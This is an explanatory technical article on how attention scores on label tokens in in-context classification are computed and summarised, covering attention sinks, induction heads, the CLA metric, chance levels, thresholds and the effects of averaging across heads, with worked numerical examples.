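# Attention to label tokens in in-context classification: how it is measured and what averaged scores show

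## What is an attention score on a label token?

In-context classification uses a language model to sort texts. The user writes a few labelled examples into the prompt, adds a new text without a label, and takes the model's prediction of what comes next as the label. The examples do not change the model's weights, so the same model can grade film reviews in one prompt and sort news items by topic in the next.

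To classify a new input from examples, a model has to carry information about the examples to the point in the text where it makes its prediction. In a transformer, the type of network behind nearly all current language models, attention is the mechanism that carries information from one place in the text to another. It gives each piece of text so far a weight between 0 and 1, which anyone with access to the model's internals can read. An attention score on a label token is the weight that one component of the model gives to a label in the examples, such as the word "positive", when the model answers. Researchers collect these scores because they seem to show directly whether the model uses the labels, and whether it uses the right ones.

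### A prompt with four labelled reviews

A demonstration is an example text followed by its label. The prompt below has four demonstrations and then the query, a fifth review with no label.

```
review: A warm and funny film that kept me smiling from start to finish. sentiment: positive
review: The plot goes nowhere and the jokes were already old twenty years ago. sentiment: negative
review: The two leads are superb and the last scene moved me to tears. sentiment: positive
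review: I looked at my watch six times before the first hour was over. sentiment: negative
review: I would gladly sit through it again tomorrow and bring all of my friends. sentiment:
```

The true label of the fifth review is positive. The reviews are made up, but the layout follows a template that *Revisiting In-Context Learning Inference Circuit in Large Language Models* (Cho, Inoue and colleagues, 2024) used for a real set of film reviews.

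Language models read text as tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Count every word, punctuation mark and line break here as one token, add the start marker that most models put in front, and the prompt is exactly 100 tokens long. (A real tokenizer, the program that cuts up the text, might give a slightly different count.) The parts then fall at these positions:

| Part of the prompt | Positions |
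|---|---|
| Start marker | 1 |
| Texts of the four demonstrations | 4–17, 24–37, 44–57, 64–77 |
| Label tokens, "positive" | 20 and 60 |
| Label tokens, "negative" | 40 and 80 |
| Text of the query | 84–98 |
| Answer position (the last colon) | 100 |

At position 100 the model outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Experimenters compare the probabilities of "positive" and "negative" and take the more probable label as the model's answer. Cho and colleagues cut every label down to a single token so that one prediction covers the whole answer. They call the colon before a label its forerunner token. Position 100 holds the query's forerunner token, and positions 19, 39, 59 and 79 hold those of the demonstrations.

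### What one attention head computes

A transformer keeps one vector, a list of numbers, for each position in the prompt. The vector starts as a representation of the token alone, and each layer of the model then adds to it. Researchers call this running vector the residual stream. Within a layer, several attention heads run in parallel and bring in information from other positions, then a feed-forward network processes each position separately.

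Each attention head produces its own set of scores, and models have many heads. Meta's technical report *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026) describes a model that is small enough for consumer hardware but still has 1,664 heads (52 layers of 32). *Revisiting In-Context Learning Inference Circuit* reports mainly on Llama 3 70B, which has 5,120 heads (80 layers of 64). Mistral-Large-Instruct-2407 has 8,448 heads (88 layers of 96), according to the specifications in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026).

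An attention head has three matrices of learned weights, $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$, which it applies to the residual stream vectors entering its layer. We write $x_j$ for the vector at position $j$. A head at position 100 uses $W_Q$ to compute a query vector, $q = W_Q x_{100}$, which encodes what kind of content would count as a match. (It is a coincidence that the query vector and the query text share a name.) The head compares this query vector with a key vector, $k_j = W_K x_j$, computed at every position. Each position also has a value vector, $v_j = W_V x_j$, which holds what the head will copy from that position.

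The comparison is a dot product. It gives one number per position, the attention logit:

$$z_j = \frac{q \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}$$

Here $d$ is the length of the query and key vectors, 128 in Muse Glimmer. A logit can be any number, positive or negative. The softmax function then converts the logits into attention scores:

$$a_j = \frac{e^{z_j}}{e^{z_1} + e^{z_2} + \dots + e^{z_{100}}}$$

A position can attend only to itself and to earlier positions, a restriction called the causal mask. The last position can therefore attend to the whole prompt. The head then multiplies each value vector by its score and adds up the results, $a_1 v_1 + \dots + a_{100} v_{100}$. Another matrix maps this sum to a vector the size of $x_{100}$, and the layer adds that vector to $x_{100}$. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) gives the same computation for all heads of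 a layer together.

The softmax divides each numerator by the sum of all 100 numerators, so the scores always sum to 1. An attention score is therefore a share, and it depends on the logits at all the other positions as much as on its own. If all the logits are equal, each token gets 0.01, so the four label tokens together get 0.04 and the two "positive" tokens get 0.02. This uniform attention is the natural baseline for the example.

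If the logits of the two "positive" tokens rise by 3 and the rest stay at zero, each of the two weighs as much as about twenty ordinary tokens, since $e^3$ is about 20. Their scores rise to 0.145 each, or 0.29 together. If the start marker at position 1 then has a logit of 8, its score is 0.96, since $e^8$ is nearly 3,000. The two "positive" tokens drop to 0.013 together, even though their logits haven't changed. The ratio between two tokens' scores depends only on the difference between their logits, so each "positive" token still gets about twenty times the score of each "negative" one.

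### Attention sinks

Trained models behave much like the case with the large logit on the start marker. An attention sink is a position, usually the first, that receives much of the attention a head does not place elsewhere. In *Attention Sink in Transformers*, a survey of more than 200 studies, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026) count a token as a sink only if it also carries little information for the task. In a typical prompt to Llama 405B, Barbero and colleagues found almost 80% of the attention on the start marker. The share varies a lot between models and layers. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) cites a measurement on a 15-billion-parameter model in which the first token received 46.7% of the attention on average across layers and 83% in one layer.

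The usual explanation is that scores must sum to 1, so a head that has no good match in the prompt must still give weight to some token. This does least harm when the token's value vector is short, because the head then adds almost nothing to the residual stream. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) reports that the value vectors of the first token are much smaller than those of other tokens, which fits this explanation. Barbero and colleagues give an example from the first layer of Gemma 7B, a Google model. When the previous token is an apostrophe, one head there puts its attention on it, and otherwise it puts its attention on the start marker. In the example they plot, the apostrophe has the longest value vector and the start marker has the shortest, so the head adds little to the residual stream unless the previous token is an apostrophe.

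*From Attention to Activation* (2024) attributes the sink's position on the first token to the causal mask, which lets each token attend only to itself and earlier tokens. The first token is therefore the only one that every position can attend to. In the paper's test, a version of the small model GPT-2 without the mask on the first ten tokens still formed a sink, but on the fifth token.

Barbero and colleagues add a reason why training would favour putting spare attention on the start marker. Attention mixes information between positions, and in a deep model too much mixing makes the vectors at different positions hard to tell apart. They changed one word in a prompt to Gemma 7B, such as "greatest" to "best", and followed the effect through the layers. The effect spread much further without the start marker than with it. The two accounts can both be true: spare attention must go somewhere,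 and it helps to have a place where it does little.

In some recent designs, the scores need not sum to 1. In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), each head has an extra learned term in the denominator of the softmax that belongs to no token. If all 100 logits in the example were zero and the extra term equalled 100, each token would get 0.005 and the scores would sum to 0.5. DeepSeek-V4 also compresses stretches of older text into blocks, so a label token outside the window of recent tokens no longer has its own score. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) reports, based on the released configuration, that 69 of Kimi K3's 93 layers use linear attention, which carries a running state of fixed size through the text instead of using a softmax over all earlier tokens. Only the other 24 layers have scores of the kind described here. Most research on label tokens concerns models with ordinary softmax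 attention, where the scores always sum to 1.

### Induction heads

The best-known account of how a label gets from a demonstration to the answer relies on induction heads. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defined them by their behaviour on a repeated sequence of random tokens. If token B followed token A earlier in the text and A appears again, an induction head at the second A attends to B, and its output makes B more likely as the next token.

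This takes two heads in different layers. The vector at B initially contains no information about A, so the later head couldn't identify B from it. The earlier head adds that information by copying from each token into the next. The key vector at B can then match the query vector at the second A.

Olsson and colleagues argued that this mechanism might account for most in-context learning. They analysed 34 transformers during training and ran more than 50,000 ablations, in which they disabled a head and observed the effect. They rated the evidence that induction heads account for most in-context learning as strong and causal for small models made only of attention layers, but as medium and correlational for large models. They measured in-context learning as the drop in prediction error between the 50th and the 500th token of a text, which covers more than classification from demonstrations.

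Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, studied a task closer to labelling. They trained a two-layer transformer, with one head per layer, on lists of made-up items and labels to predict the label of an item from the list. The first head learned to copy each item into the label token after it. The second learned to attend from the query item to the label token that now held the same item, and to copy that label. In a simplified version of the model, they could describe all of training with 19 parameters. Three of them grew large. These were the three that an induction head needs, and a model with only those three learned the task just as well.

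Real reviews are harder, because the fifth review in the prompt repeats none of the other four. A match has to rest on similarity. Olsson and colleagues had suggested that induction heads might work in this looser way, and Cho and colleagues looked for the steps in large models. In terms of the example, it goes like this. Early layers first gather the content of each review at the colon that follows it, for the first demonstration at position 19. Then:

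1. A head at the label token copies that content one position forward, from 19 to 20. The vector at position 20 now holds the label "positive" together with a summary of the review it belongs to.
2. In a later layer, a head at position 100 compares the content of the fifth review with the combined vectors at 20, 40, 60 and 80. Where the match is good the score is high, and the head copies the label from there into the residual stream at position 100, which raises the probability of that label as the answer.

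The evidence for the first step is fairly direct. Cho and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the vectors at the colons and then applied it to the vectors at the label tokens. It still identified the kind of review that came before, even when they had replaced the label with a wrong one. They also found this copying between neighbouring tokens throughout the prompt, so it is not specific to labels. A score on position 20 therefore means different things at different layers. In the first layer the position holds little more than the word "positive", and dozens of layers later it also holds information about the review.

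The term "induction head" has become looser than its original definition, which does not involve labels. Cho and colleagues count any head as an induction head if its scores on the label tokens add up to more than five times the uniform share, with no test on repeated random tokens. A head can pass that threshold while attending mostly to the wrong labels.

For the 100-token prompt, each of the 1,664 heads in a model like Muse Glimmer has four scores on label tokens. One head might give those tokens 0.6 in total, nearly all of it on the two "positive" tokens. Another might give them 0.001 in total, far below the 0.04 they would get if attention were uniform. The model containing both heads may well answer "positive" correctly. What can we learn from a high or low score about how the model classifies?

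## How is attention to label tokens turned into a number?

A model with 1,664 heads produces 6,656 scores on the four label tokens of the example prompt, and another 6,656 for each new query. These are too many to read one by one, so researchers reduce them to one or two numbers per head. These numbers mostly measure how much of a head's attention goes to labels, and how much of that goes to the right label.

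### Label mass and correct label assignment

Let $\mathcal{L}$ be the set of positions that hold label tokens, and $\mathcal{L}^+$ the positions among them where the token is the query's true label. In the example $\mathcal{L}$ is {20, 40, 60, 80}. The fifth review is positive, so $\mathcal{L}^+$ is {20, 60}. If $a_i$ is the score that a head gives to position $i$ from the answer position, then

$$\text{label mass} = \sum_{i \in \mathcal{L}} a_i \qquad\qquad \text{correct-label mass} = \sum_{i \in \mathcal{L}^+} a_i$$

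$$\text{CLA} = \frac{\text{correct-label mass}}{\text{label mass}}$$

Cho and colleagues defined CLA (correct label assignment) in an appendix to their study, which came out in October 2024 and appeared at ICLR, a machine learning conference, in 2025. The sets contain positions rather than words, so the word "positive" in the text of a review would not count.

If a head gives 0.27 of its attention to each "positive" token and 0.03 to each "negative" one, the correct labels get 0.54 and the wrong ones 0.06, so its label mass is 0.60 and its CLA is 0.9. The remaining 0.40 goes to the other 96 tokens and has no effect on CLA. A second head gives 0.005 in total to the correct labels and 0.005 to the wrong ones. Its label mass is 0.01, a quarter of what uniform attention would give, and its CLA is 0.5.

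A third head might put 0.0009 of its attention on the correct labels and 0.0001 on the wrong ones. Its CLA is 0.9, the same as the first head's, although its label mass is 600 times smaller. CLA measures only how a head divides its attention among the labels. Because a softmax score is never exactly zero, every head has a CLA on this prompt, including heads whose function is unrelated to labels. Cho and colleagues note that their measure leaves out the absolute amount of attention and that most heads give labels very little.

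They measured Llama 3 with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, and Falcon with 7 billion and 40 billion. They ran the larger model of each pair with weights rounded to 4 bits. They drew 512 texts at random from each of six classification datasets and put four demonstrations in front of each text, which gives 3,072 prompts per model. Their main results are averages over the six datasets. For CLA, they computed a value for each head on each prompt and plotted two curves across the layers, one for the average over heads and one for the best head. For a third curve, they compared the residual stream vectors directly, without heads or the learned matrices $W_Q$ and $W_K$.

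### From attention logits to CLA

A CLA of 0.57 sounds like a weak preference. To see how weak, we can work out what it means for the attention logits.

Suppose all wrong label tokens have the same logit $z$ and all correct ones have the logit $z + D$. Let $n^+$ be the number of correct label tokens and $n^-$ the number of wrong ones. Every score in CLA has the same softmax denominator, which cancels. What remains is

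$$\text{CLA} = \frac{n^+ e^{z+D}}{n^+ e^{z+D} + n^- e^{z}} = \frac{n^+ e^{D}}{n^+ e^{D} + n^-}$$

With equal numbers of correct and wrong labels, CLA depends on $D$ alone:

| Logit advantage $D$ | CLA |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.3 | 0.57 |
| 1 | 0.73 |
| 2.2 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 0.95 |

At $D = 0.3$, each correct label token gets 35% more attention than each wrong one, since $e^{0.3}$ is about 1.35. The head with 0.54 and 0.06 has a $D$ of 2.2, and so does the head with 0.0009 and 0.0001.

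The formula for CLA includes only the label tokens, so an attention sink doesn't affect it. When the logits of the two "positive" tokens were 3 and all others were zero, the label mass was 0.31 and CLA was 0.95. Raising the start marker's logit to 8 cut the label mass to 0.014 but left CLA unchanged.

The counts do matter. A head with $D = 0.3$ has a CLA of 0.57 when two of the four labels are correct, 0.31 when one is, and 0.80 when three are. Someone who wants to compare prompts with different counts can solve the formula for $D$:

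$$D = \ln\frac{\text{CLA}}{1 - \text{CLA}} - \ln\frac{n^+}{n^-}$$

The formula needs at least one correct and one wrong label in the prompt. It also treats all correct labels alike, which real heads don't. Suppose the "positive" token at position 20 has a logit of 4 because its review closely resembles the query, and the other three labels have a logit of 0. The average logit of the correct labels is then 2 above that of the wrong ones, so the formula would give a CLA of 0.88. The actual CLA is 0.97, which corresponds to $D = 3.3$. It is higher because the exponential gives most of the weight to the single good match, so one demonstration can produce a high CLA.

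In their appendix, Cho and colleagues write the logit without the division by $\sqrt{d}$ that standard attention includes, so anyone who uses this formula to recompute CLA from the model's weights can get the wrong value. With vectors of length 128, leaving out the division makes every logit 11.3 times larger. A true $D$ of 0.3 would become 3.4, and the CLA would be 0.97 instead of 0.57.

In the simplified two-layer model of Muşat and colleagues, a single trained parameter, $\beta$, takes the place of $D$. If the first head copies each item cleanly into its label, and the items are unit vectors at right angles to each other, then the correct label has the logit $\beta$ and every wrong label has the logit 0. For their proofs about the order of learning, they count a parameter as having emerged once it reaches 1/2. In a list of eight pairs, a $\beta$ of 1/2 gives a CLA of only 0.19, where a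 head without any preference would have 0.125. By this criterion a parameter can emerge long before the head reliably picks out the right label. (A reader of that paper should also know that its "attention score" is the number before the softmax, which is the attention logit here.)

### The chance level

If $D$ is zero, CLA equals $n^+/(n^+ + n^-)$, the share of demonstrations that carry the correct label. This is the chance level, the CLA of a head that treats all label tokens alike. It is 0.5 in the example prompt, but it depends on the number of classes. If a dataset has $|\mathbb{Y}|$ equally common classes, and the experimenter draws demonstrations at random, the chance level is $1/|\mathbb{Y}|$ on average. For the six datasets of Cho and colleagues that gives:

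| Dataset | Label tokens | Chance level | Prompts with no correct label |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | negative, positive | 0.50 | 6% |
| MR | negative, positive | 0.50 | 6% |
| Financial Phrasebank | negative, neutral, positive | 0.33 | 20% |
| AGNews | world, sports, business, science | 0.25 | 32% |
| SST-5 | poor, bad, neutral, good, great | 0.20 | 41% |
| TREC | short, entity, description, person, location, number | 0.17 | 48% |
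| Average | | 0.325 | 26% |

The average of 0.325 equals the 32.5% accuracy that Cho and colleagues list for random prediction. A CLA of 0.5 is chance level on SST-2 but three times chance on TREC, so an average over the six datasets means little unless it is compared with 0.325.

The last column follows from having only four demonstrations. With six equally common classes, each demonstration has a different class from the query with probability 5/6, and all four do with probability $(5/6)^4$, or 48%. The correct-label mass on such a prompt is zero, so every head has a CLA of zero there, however well it works. Cho and colleagues make no exception for these prompts in their definition, and they describe the inputs of their main ablation tests as unfiltered. They also studied these prompts separately, because they expected the model to work differently on them.

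The chance level of 0.325 already includes these zeros. Removing prompts without a correct label raises it to about 0.42, still assuming balanced classes. A CLA of 0.40 would be above chance before filtering and below chance after it.

Unbalanced classes also raise the chance level, because a common class is likely to appear in both the query and the demonstrations. If class $c$ makes up a share $p_c$ of the dataset, the chance level is $\sum_c p_c^2$. For three classes with shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, it is 0.46, compared with 0.33 for three equal classes. Computing $n^+/(n^+ + n^-)$ for each prompt and averaging the results accounts for the imbalance, because it uses the labels actually in each prompt.

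### Thresholds for counting heads

CLA scores each head, but many questions are about how many heads do a job and in which layers. To answer these, Cho and colleagues mark heads that pass a threshold. For a prompt with $k$ demonstrations and $n$ tokens, they call a head an induction head if its label mass is above $5k/n$, which is five times the uniform share, and a correct induction head if its correct-label mass is above $5k/(|\mathbb{Y}|n)$.

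The second threshold is also five times the uniform share if each class has an equal share of the demonstrations. In the example the thresholds are $5 \times 4 / 100 = 0.20$ for all labels and half of that, 0.10, for the correct ones. Here is how six possible heads would fare:

| On correct labels | On wrong labels | Label mass | CLA | Induction head? | Correct induction head? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
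| 0.54 | 0.06 | 0.60 | 0.90 | yes | yes |
| 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.50 | yes | yes |
| 0.12 | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.30 | yes | yes |
| 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.27 | yes | no |
| 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.12 | 0.92 | no | yes |
| 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.50 | no | no |

The head in the second row attends equally to correct and wrong labels and still counts as correct. So does any head that clears the first threshold and splits its attention evenly between two balanced classes, because half of anything above 0.20 is above 0.10. The head in the third row also counts as correct, even though it gives more than twice as much attention to the wrong labels as to the correct ones. A "correct induction head" is therefore one that gives a lot of attention to the correct labels, but not necessarily more than to the wrong ones.

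Failing the second threshold is more informative. If a head's label mass is above $5k/n$ and its correct-label mass is below $5k/(|\mathbb{Y}|n)$, its CLA must be below $1/|\mathbb{Y}|$, which is worse than an even split over balanced classes. The prompt can be at fault, though, because no head can pass when the correct label is missing. Under random sampling, this happens in nearly half of the TREC prompts. The fifth row also shows that, if the two conditions are applied exactly as written, a head can count as a correct induction head without counting as an induction head.

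Both thresholds depend on prompt length. If the reviews were four times as long, the prompt would have roughly 400 tokens and a label mass of 0.05 would be enough. Very short demonstrations raise the thresholds. With fewer than five tokens per demonstration, $5k/n$ is above 1, and no head can reach it. The thresholds therefore can't be used for most toy models, where a demonstration is often just one item and one label.

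Cho and colleagues use the same factor of five for the earlier step, in which a head at a label token copies from the colon before it. They mark a head if its score on that colon is at least $5/n$, where $n$ is now the number of tokens before the label. The threshold is 0.26 for a label at position 20 of the example and 0.06 for one at position 80. Label mass and CLA don't include this score because it measures attention from a label token.

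To see whether different tasks use the same heads, they count the prompts in each dataset on which each head passes as a correct induction head. To compare two datasets, they take the smaller of each head's two counts, add these up over all heads, double the sum, and divide it by the total of all counts. If one head passed on 400 prompts of one dataset and 200 of the other, and no other head passed, the overlap would be $2 \times 200 / 600$, or 0.67. A head that attends to every label equally can pass in both datasets, so some of the overlap may come from heads that don't distinguish between labels.

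### Scores from toy models

Other researchers had already used similar measures to follow how in-context learning develops as small models are trained from scratch on artificial tasks. They call such quantities progress measures.

Reddy (2024), in *The Mechanistic Basis of Data Dependence and Abrupt Learning*, trained a network with two attention layers of one head each. Every sequence had eight pairs of an item and a label, followed by a target item for the network to label. Reddy tracked four quantities, each averaged over 1,000 test sequences:

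- Target-labels association (TLA2) is the total attention from the target to the eight labels in the second layer. This is label mass.
- Target-item-label association (TILA2) is the attention from the target to the correct label in the second layer, which is correct-label mass.
- Item-label association (ILA1) is the attention from a token to the one before it in the first layer. It tracks the copying step.
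- Context-label accuracy is the probability that the network answers with any of the labels in the sequence.

Reddy abbreviates the last one to CLA. It is a property of the network's answers and is unrelated to correct label assignment, which has the same initials.

Label mass rose before correct-label mass. There were 32 possible labels, so a blind guess is right 3% of the time. The network first learned to guess among the eight labels in its context, which is right 12.5% of the time, and label mass rose during this phase. Correct-label mass rose later, together with a sudden jump to perfect accuracy. During the slow phase, a head's label mass could therefore grow while its correct label assignment stayed close to the chance level of 1/8. Reddy then tested whether the first rise was necessary for the second. In a reduced model with three attention parameters, the jump still happened after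 Reddy switched off the parameter that lets the target attend more to labels than to items.

In *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2024), two-layer models saw two images of handwritten characters, each followed by a label, and then a query image from one of the same two classes. The paper defines a head's induction strength as its attention from the query to the correct label minus its attention to the incorrect one. In the sequence "A 0 B 1 A", the correct label is 0, so induction strength is the fifth token's attention to the second token minus its attention to the fourth. It ranges from −1 to 1.

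The difference combines the two quantities from the start of this section:

$$\text{correct-label mass} - \text{wrong-label mass} = \text{label mass} \times (2\,\text{CLA} - 1)$$

The difference is 0.48 for the head with 0.54 and 0.06, and 0.0008 for the head with 0.0009 and 0.0001, so unlike CLA it distinguishes the two. But it gives the same value, 0.1, to a head with 0.1 on the correct label and nothing on the wrong one as to a head with 0.5 and 0.4. A head that attends strongly but equally to both labels gets zero, the same as a head that ignores them. Singh and colleagues saw a plateau in training where the model gave each of the two labels in the sequence about equal probability. If a head splits its attention evenly between the labels at that stage, the difference can't show a rise in label mass.

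When the researchers switched off all but one of the eight heads in the second layer of their model, the remaining head's accuracy correlated well with its induction strength. The strongest head alone reached about 98%. Removing a single head was a poorer test because the others made up for it, and accuracy was still about 98% without the strongest head.

The difference between attention to the correct label and attention to the wrong ones works best with one correct and one wrong label. In a 100-token prompt with four classes and one demonstration of each, uniform attention gives 0.01 to the correct label and 0.03 in total to the three wrong ones. The difference is −0.02, which looks like a preference against the correct label. Subtracting the average score per wrong token instead of the total makes the difference zero.

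Cho and colleagues use a score for real models that behaves similarly. They add up a head's attention to the labels of each class, multiply each sum by the number of tokens in the prompt, $n$, and apply a softmax. The result is a predicted probability for each label, which they compare with the model's actual output. With two classes, this probability depends only on $n$ times the difference between the two sums. In the 100-token prompt, the head with 0.54 and 0.06 gives the correct label a probability of almost 1, and the head with 0.0009 and 0.0001 gives it 0.52. A head with 0.04 and 0.02 gives it 0.88. Multiplying by $n$ is a convention, and it makes the same attention scores count for more in a longer prompt.

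### Dividing by part of the prompt

Correct-label mass is a share of all attention, and CLA is a share of the attention on labels. Researchers can also divide by the attention on other parts of the prompt. *A Implies B* (2024), a study of how language models solve small logic puzzles, does this for some heads in Google's Gemma-2-9B. Each prompt contains four solved puzzles and then a new one. For one head near the end of the computation, the study reports that about 80% of its attention within the relevant context, which excludes the solved puzzles, falls on the correct fact. If half of the head's attention fell on the solved puzzles, the correct fact would get about 40% of the total. For a different head, the study reports a share above 85% without this restriction, so the two percentages may have different denominators.

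For classification, one would leave out the attention sink and divide the label mass by the attention on the remaining tokens. In the earlier case with the large logit on the start marker, the label mass was 0.014, which is 0.31 of the attention on the other 99 tokens. That is almost exactly the label mass without the sink. This makes heads with different sinks easier to compare, but how much the head copies from the labels still depends on the original 0.014.

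### Choices that change the number

When a label spans several tokens, a researcher still has to decide which of them to count. Cho and colleagues avoid this in their datasets by choosing short labels, but one of their examples uses professions as classes, and the tokenizer splits "Researcher" into "Research" and "er" while leaving "Singer" whole. Suppose a prompt has one demonstration of each, the correct label is "Researcher", and a head gives 0.30 of its attention to "Research", 0.10 to "er" and 0.10 to "Singer". CLA is 0.75 if we count only the first piece of each label, 0.80 if we count all pieces, and 0.50 if we count only the last. Counting all pieces also raises the chance level from 1/2 to 2/3, because the correct label now has two of the three tokens. The first piece is a natural choice at the answer position because the model has to produce it next, but it can't distinguish labels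 that begin with the same piece.

The score also depends on the position from which attention is measured. In the toy models the sequence ends with the query item, so the item and the answer position are the same token. In a real prompt the query text comes first, then a word such as "sentiment", then the colon, and some of the search may happen before the colon. *A Implies B* reports that in its logic puzzles, one group of heads finds the relevant rule from the position of the variable in the question. Another group carries the result to the final colon, and further heads then look up the facts from there. Measuring attention only at the colon would miss the first group. In the review example, a head at position 97 could likewise attend to the labels before the model reaches position 100.

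The studies define a "correct" label token differently. For Cho and colleagues, a label token is correct if it matches the true label of the query. That definition doesn't work in the toy models, because Singh and colleagues assign labels to the characters at random in every sequence, so no character has a true label outside its sequence. There, the correct label is the one that follows the example of the same class. In most of their experiments each class has only one image, so the query exactly repeats an earlier image, whereas two positive film reviews may have nothing in common except that they are positive. With graded labels such as those of SST-5, CLA also treats near misses like any other error, so when the true label is "good", attention to "great" counts against a head as much as attention to "poor".

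In a prompt with accurate labels, the two definitions pick out the same tokens. They come apart once someone changes the labels. Suppose the first two demonstrations swap labels, so that position 20 reads "negative" and position 40 reads "positive". A head that matches reviews by their content still gives 0.27 each to positions 20 and 60, which follow the positive reviews, and 0.03 each to the other two:

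| Labels in the prompt | CLA, correct = the word "positive" | CLA, correct = label after a positive review |
|---|---|---|
| All accurate | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| First two swapped | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| All four flipped | 0.1 | 0.9 |

The head does the same thing in all three rows. The last column shows that the head finds the similar reviews, and the middle column shows how much of what it copies is the word "positive". Which column should track accuracy depends on which answer the experimenter counts as correct. In one of Reddy's tests, items have different labels in the sequence than they had in training, and the network is correct if it answers with the new label. With all four labels flipped, that rule would make "negative" the correct answer for the fifth review, and the head, whose CLA in the middle column is 0.1, would push the model towards that answer.

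## What does averaging do to the score?

A layer of Llama 3 70B has 64 heads, so 3,072 prompts produce nearly 200,000 values of CLA per layer. Researchers average these values over heads, prompts and datasets to get the single point per layer in a published curve. The result depends on the order in which they average and divide.

### Two averages over heads

Since CLA is a ratio, a researcher can compute it for each head in a layer and average the results. The alternative is to average the attention scores over the heads and compute the ratio once, at the end. If head $h$ has correct-label mass $c_h$ and label mass $m_h$, and there are $H$ heads, the two averages are

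$$\text{mean of ratios} = \frac{1}{H}\sum_h \frac{c_h}{m_h} \qquad\qquad \text{ratio of means} = \frac{\sum_h c_h}{\sum_h m_h}$$

They sound alike but can differ a lot. Here is an invented layer of ten heads, in which one head attends strongly to the labels and nine barely attend to them:

| | On correct labels | On wrong labels | Label mass | CLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The strong head | 0.54 | 0.06 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
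| Each of the nine weak heads | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.50 |
| Mean attention of all ten | 0.0585 | 0.0105 | 0.069 | 0.85 |

The mean of the ten CLAs is $(0.9 + 9 \times 0.5)/10$, or 0.54, which suggests that the layer barely favors the correct label. The CLA of the mean attention is 0.85, which suggests a strong preference for it. The mean of the CLAs counts every head equally, so the nine nearly idle heads determine most of it. The CLA of the mean attention weights each head by its label mass, and the strong head has 87% of the total.

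The mean label mass of 0.069 is well above the 0.04 that uniform attention would give in the 100-token prompt, but nine of the ten heads are at a quarter of the uniform share, and no head is near 0.069.

The gap between the two averages has a simple form:

$$\text{ratio of means} - \text{mean of ratios} = \frac{\text{Cov}(m_h, \text{CLA}_h)}{\text{mean of } m_h}$$

The covariance is positive when the heads that attend most to labels also favour the correct ones. In the ten-head layer the gap is 0.31. The covariance can also be negative. Suppose the strong head gives 0.30 to the correct labels and 0.30 to the wrong ones, while each weak head gives 0.009 to the correct labels and 0.001 to the wrong ones. The mean of ratios is then 0.86, and the ratio of means is 0.55. A reader who saw only the 0.86 would think the layer is selective, although the one head that copies much from the labels doesn't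 distinguish between correct and wrong ones.

In a larger layer, a single strong head barely changes the mean of ratios. With one strong head from the table and 63 weak ones, the mean of ratios is 0.506 and the ratio of means is 0.70. The mean of ratios would reach 0.57 if eleven of the heads had a CLA of 0.9, or if all 64 had a slight preference and none a strong one.

Cho and colleagues describe their head average in two ways. The figure caption and main text of *Revisiting In-Context Learning Inference Circuit in Large Language Models* refer to attention scores averaged over all heads, which suggests the ratio of means. The appendix gives a more specific formula, which adds up the heads' CLAs and divides by the number of heads. This is the mean of ratios. According to the appendix, the average can be unremarkable while the model is accurate because most heads give the labels very little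 attention. That explanation fits the mean of ratios much better, since heads that give the labels little attention have little weight in a ratio of means. The curve is therefore most likely a mean of ratios.

Cho and colleagues find that the head average is low and infer that most heads copy label information almost at random, which would push the model towards the most frequent label in the demonstrations. They add that each of these heads may contribute little, but the mean of ratios doesn't show how much they contribute together. In the ten-head layer, the nine near-random heads have a combined label mass of 0.09, compared with 0.60 for the strong one, so they would probably push the model only weakly. With 63 such heads, the combined mass would be 0.63, and they could matter as much as the strong head.

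Many of the heads in the average also attend to tokens other than the labels. Cho and colleagues plotted the attention of two layers of Llama 3 70B on one prompt. In layer 21 most heads attended to the text of the query, and in layer 2 most attended to separators such as line breaks and colons. The CLAs of these heads still have full weight in the mean of ratios.

The same figure has a third curve, for the residual stream vectors without the heads' learned matrices. It is also low, partly because Cho and colleagues use a different formula for it, dividing each dot product by the sum of the dot products without taking exponentials first. If one correct label has a dot product of 11 and one wrong label has 10, this formula gives 0.52, where a softmax would give 0.73. The gap between this curve and the others therefore reflects both the change of formula and the effect of the heads.

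### Heads with opposite preferences

The two averages agree when all heads have the same label mass, but even then they can combine heads that do opposite things. Kawata and Suzuki (2026) give a small example in *Transformers as Measure-Theoretic Associative Memory*, a mostly mathematical study of how attention retrieves the relevant part of a long context. To check their theory, they trained a network with one attention layer of four heads. Each input had 5,000 tokens, and each token had a number and a tag, either +1 or −1. A query token at the end also had a tag. The network had to predict a quantity that depended only on the tokens with the query's tag.

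After training on 64 examples, they measured attention from the query token on 1,000 others. About half of the context tokens had each tag, so uniform attention would give every token a weight of $2 \times 10^{-4}$. The last column below is the counterpart of CLA, calculated from the published weights:

| Head | Weight per same-tag token (×10⁻⁴) | Weight per other-tag token (×10⁻⁴) | Share on same tag |
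|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.96 | 2.04 | 0.49 |
| 1 | 0.00 | 4.00 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 4.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 4.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Mean | 2.49 | 1.51 | 0.62 |

Two heads attend only to matching tokens and one attends only to the others. The mean score is 0.62, which suggests a mild lean towards matching tokens that no individual head has. Four heads at 0.62 each would give the same mean, as would many other combinations.

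The network relied heavily on the query even though the average score was modest. When Kawata and Suzuki swapped the query tokens between examples, the mean squared error rose from 0.014 to 0.775. The head that attends to the wrong tokens isn't necessarily faulty, because later parts of the network can subtract what it copies.

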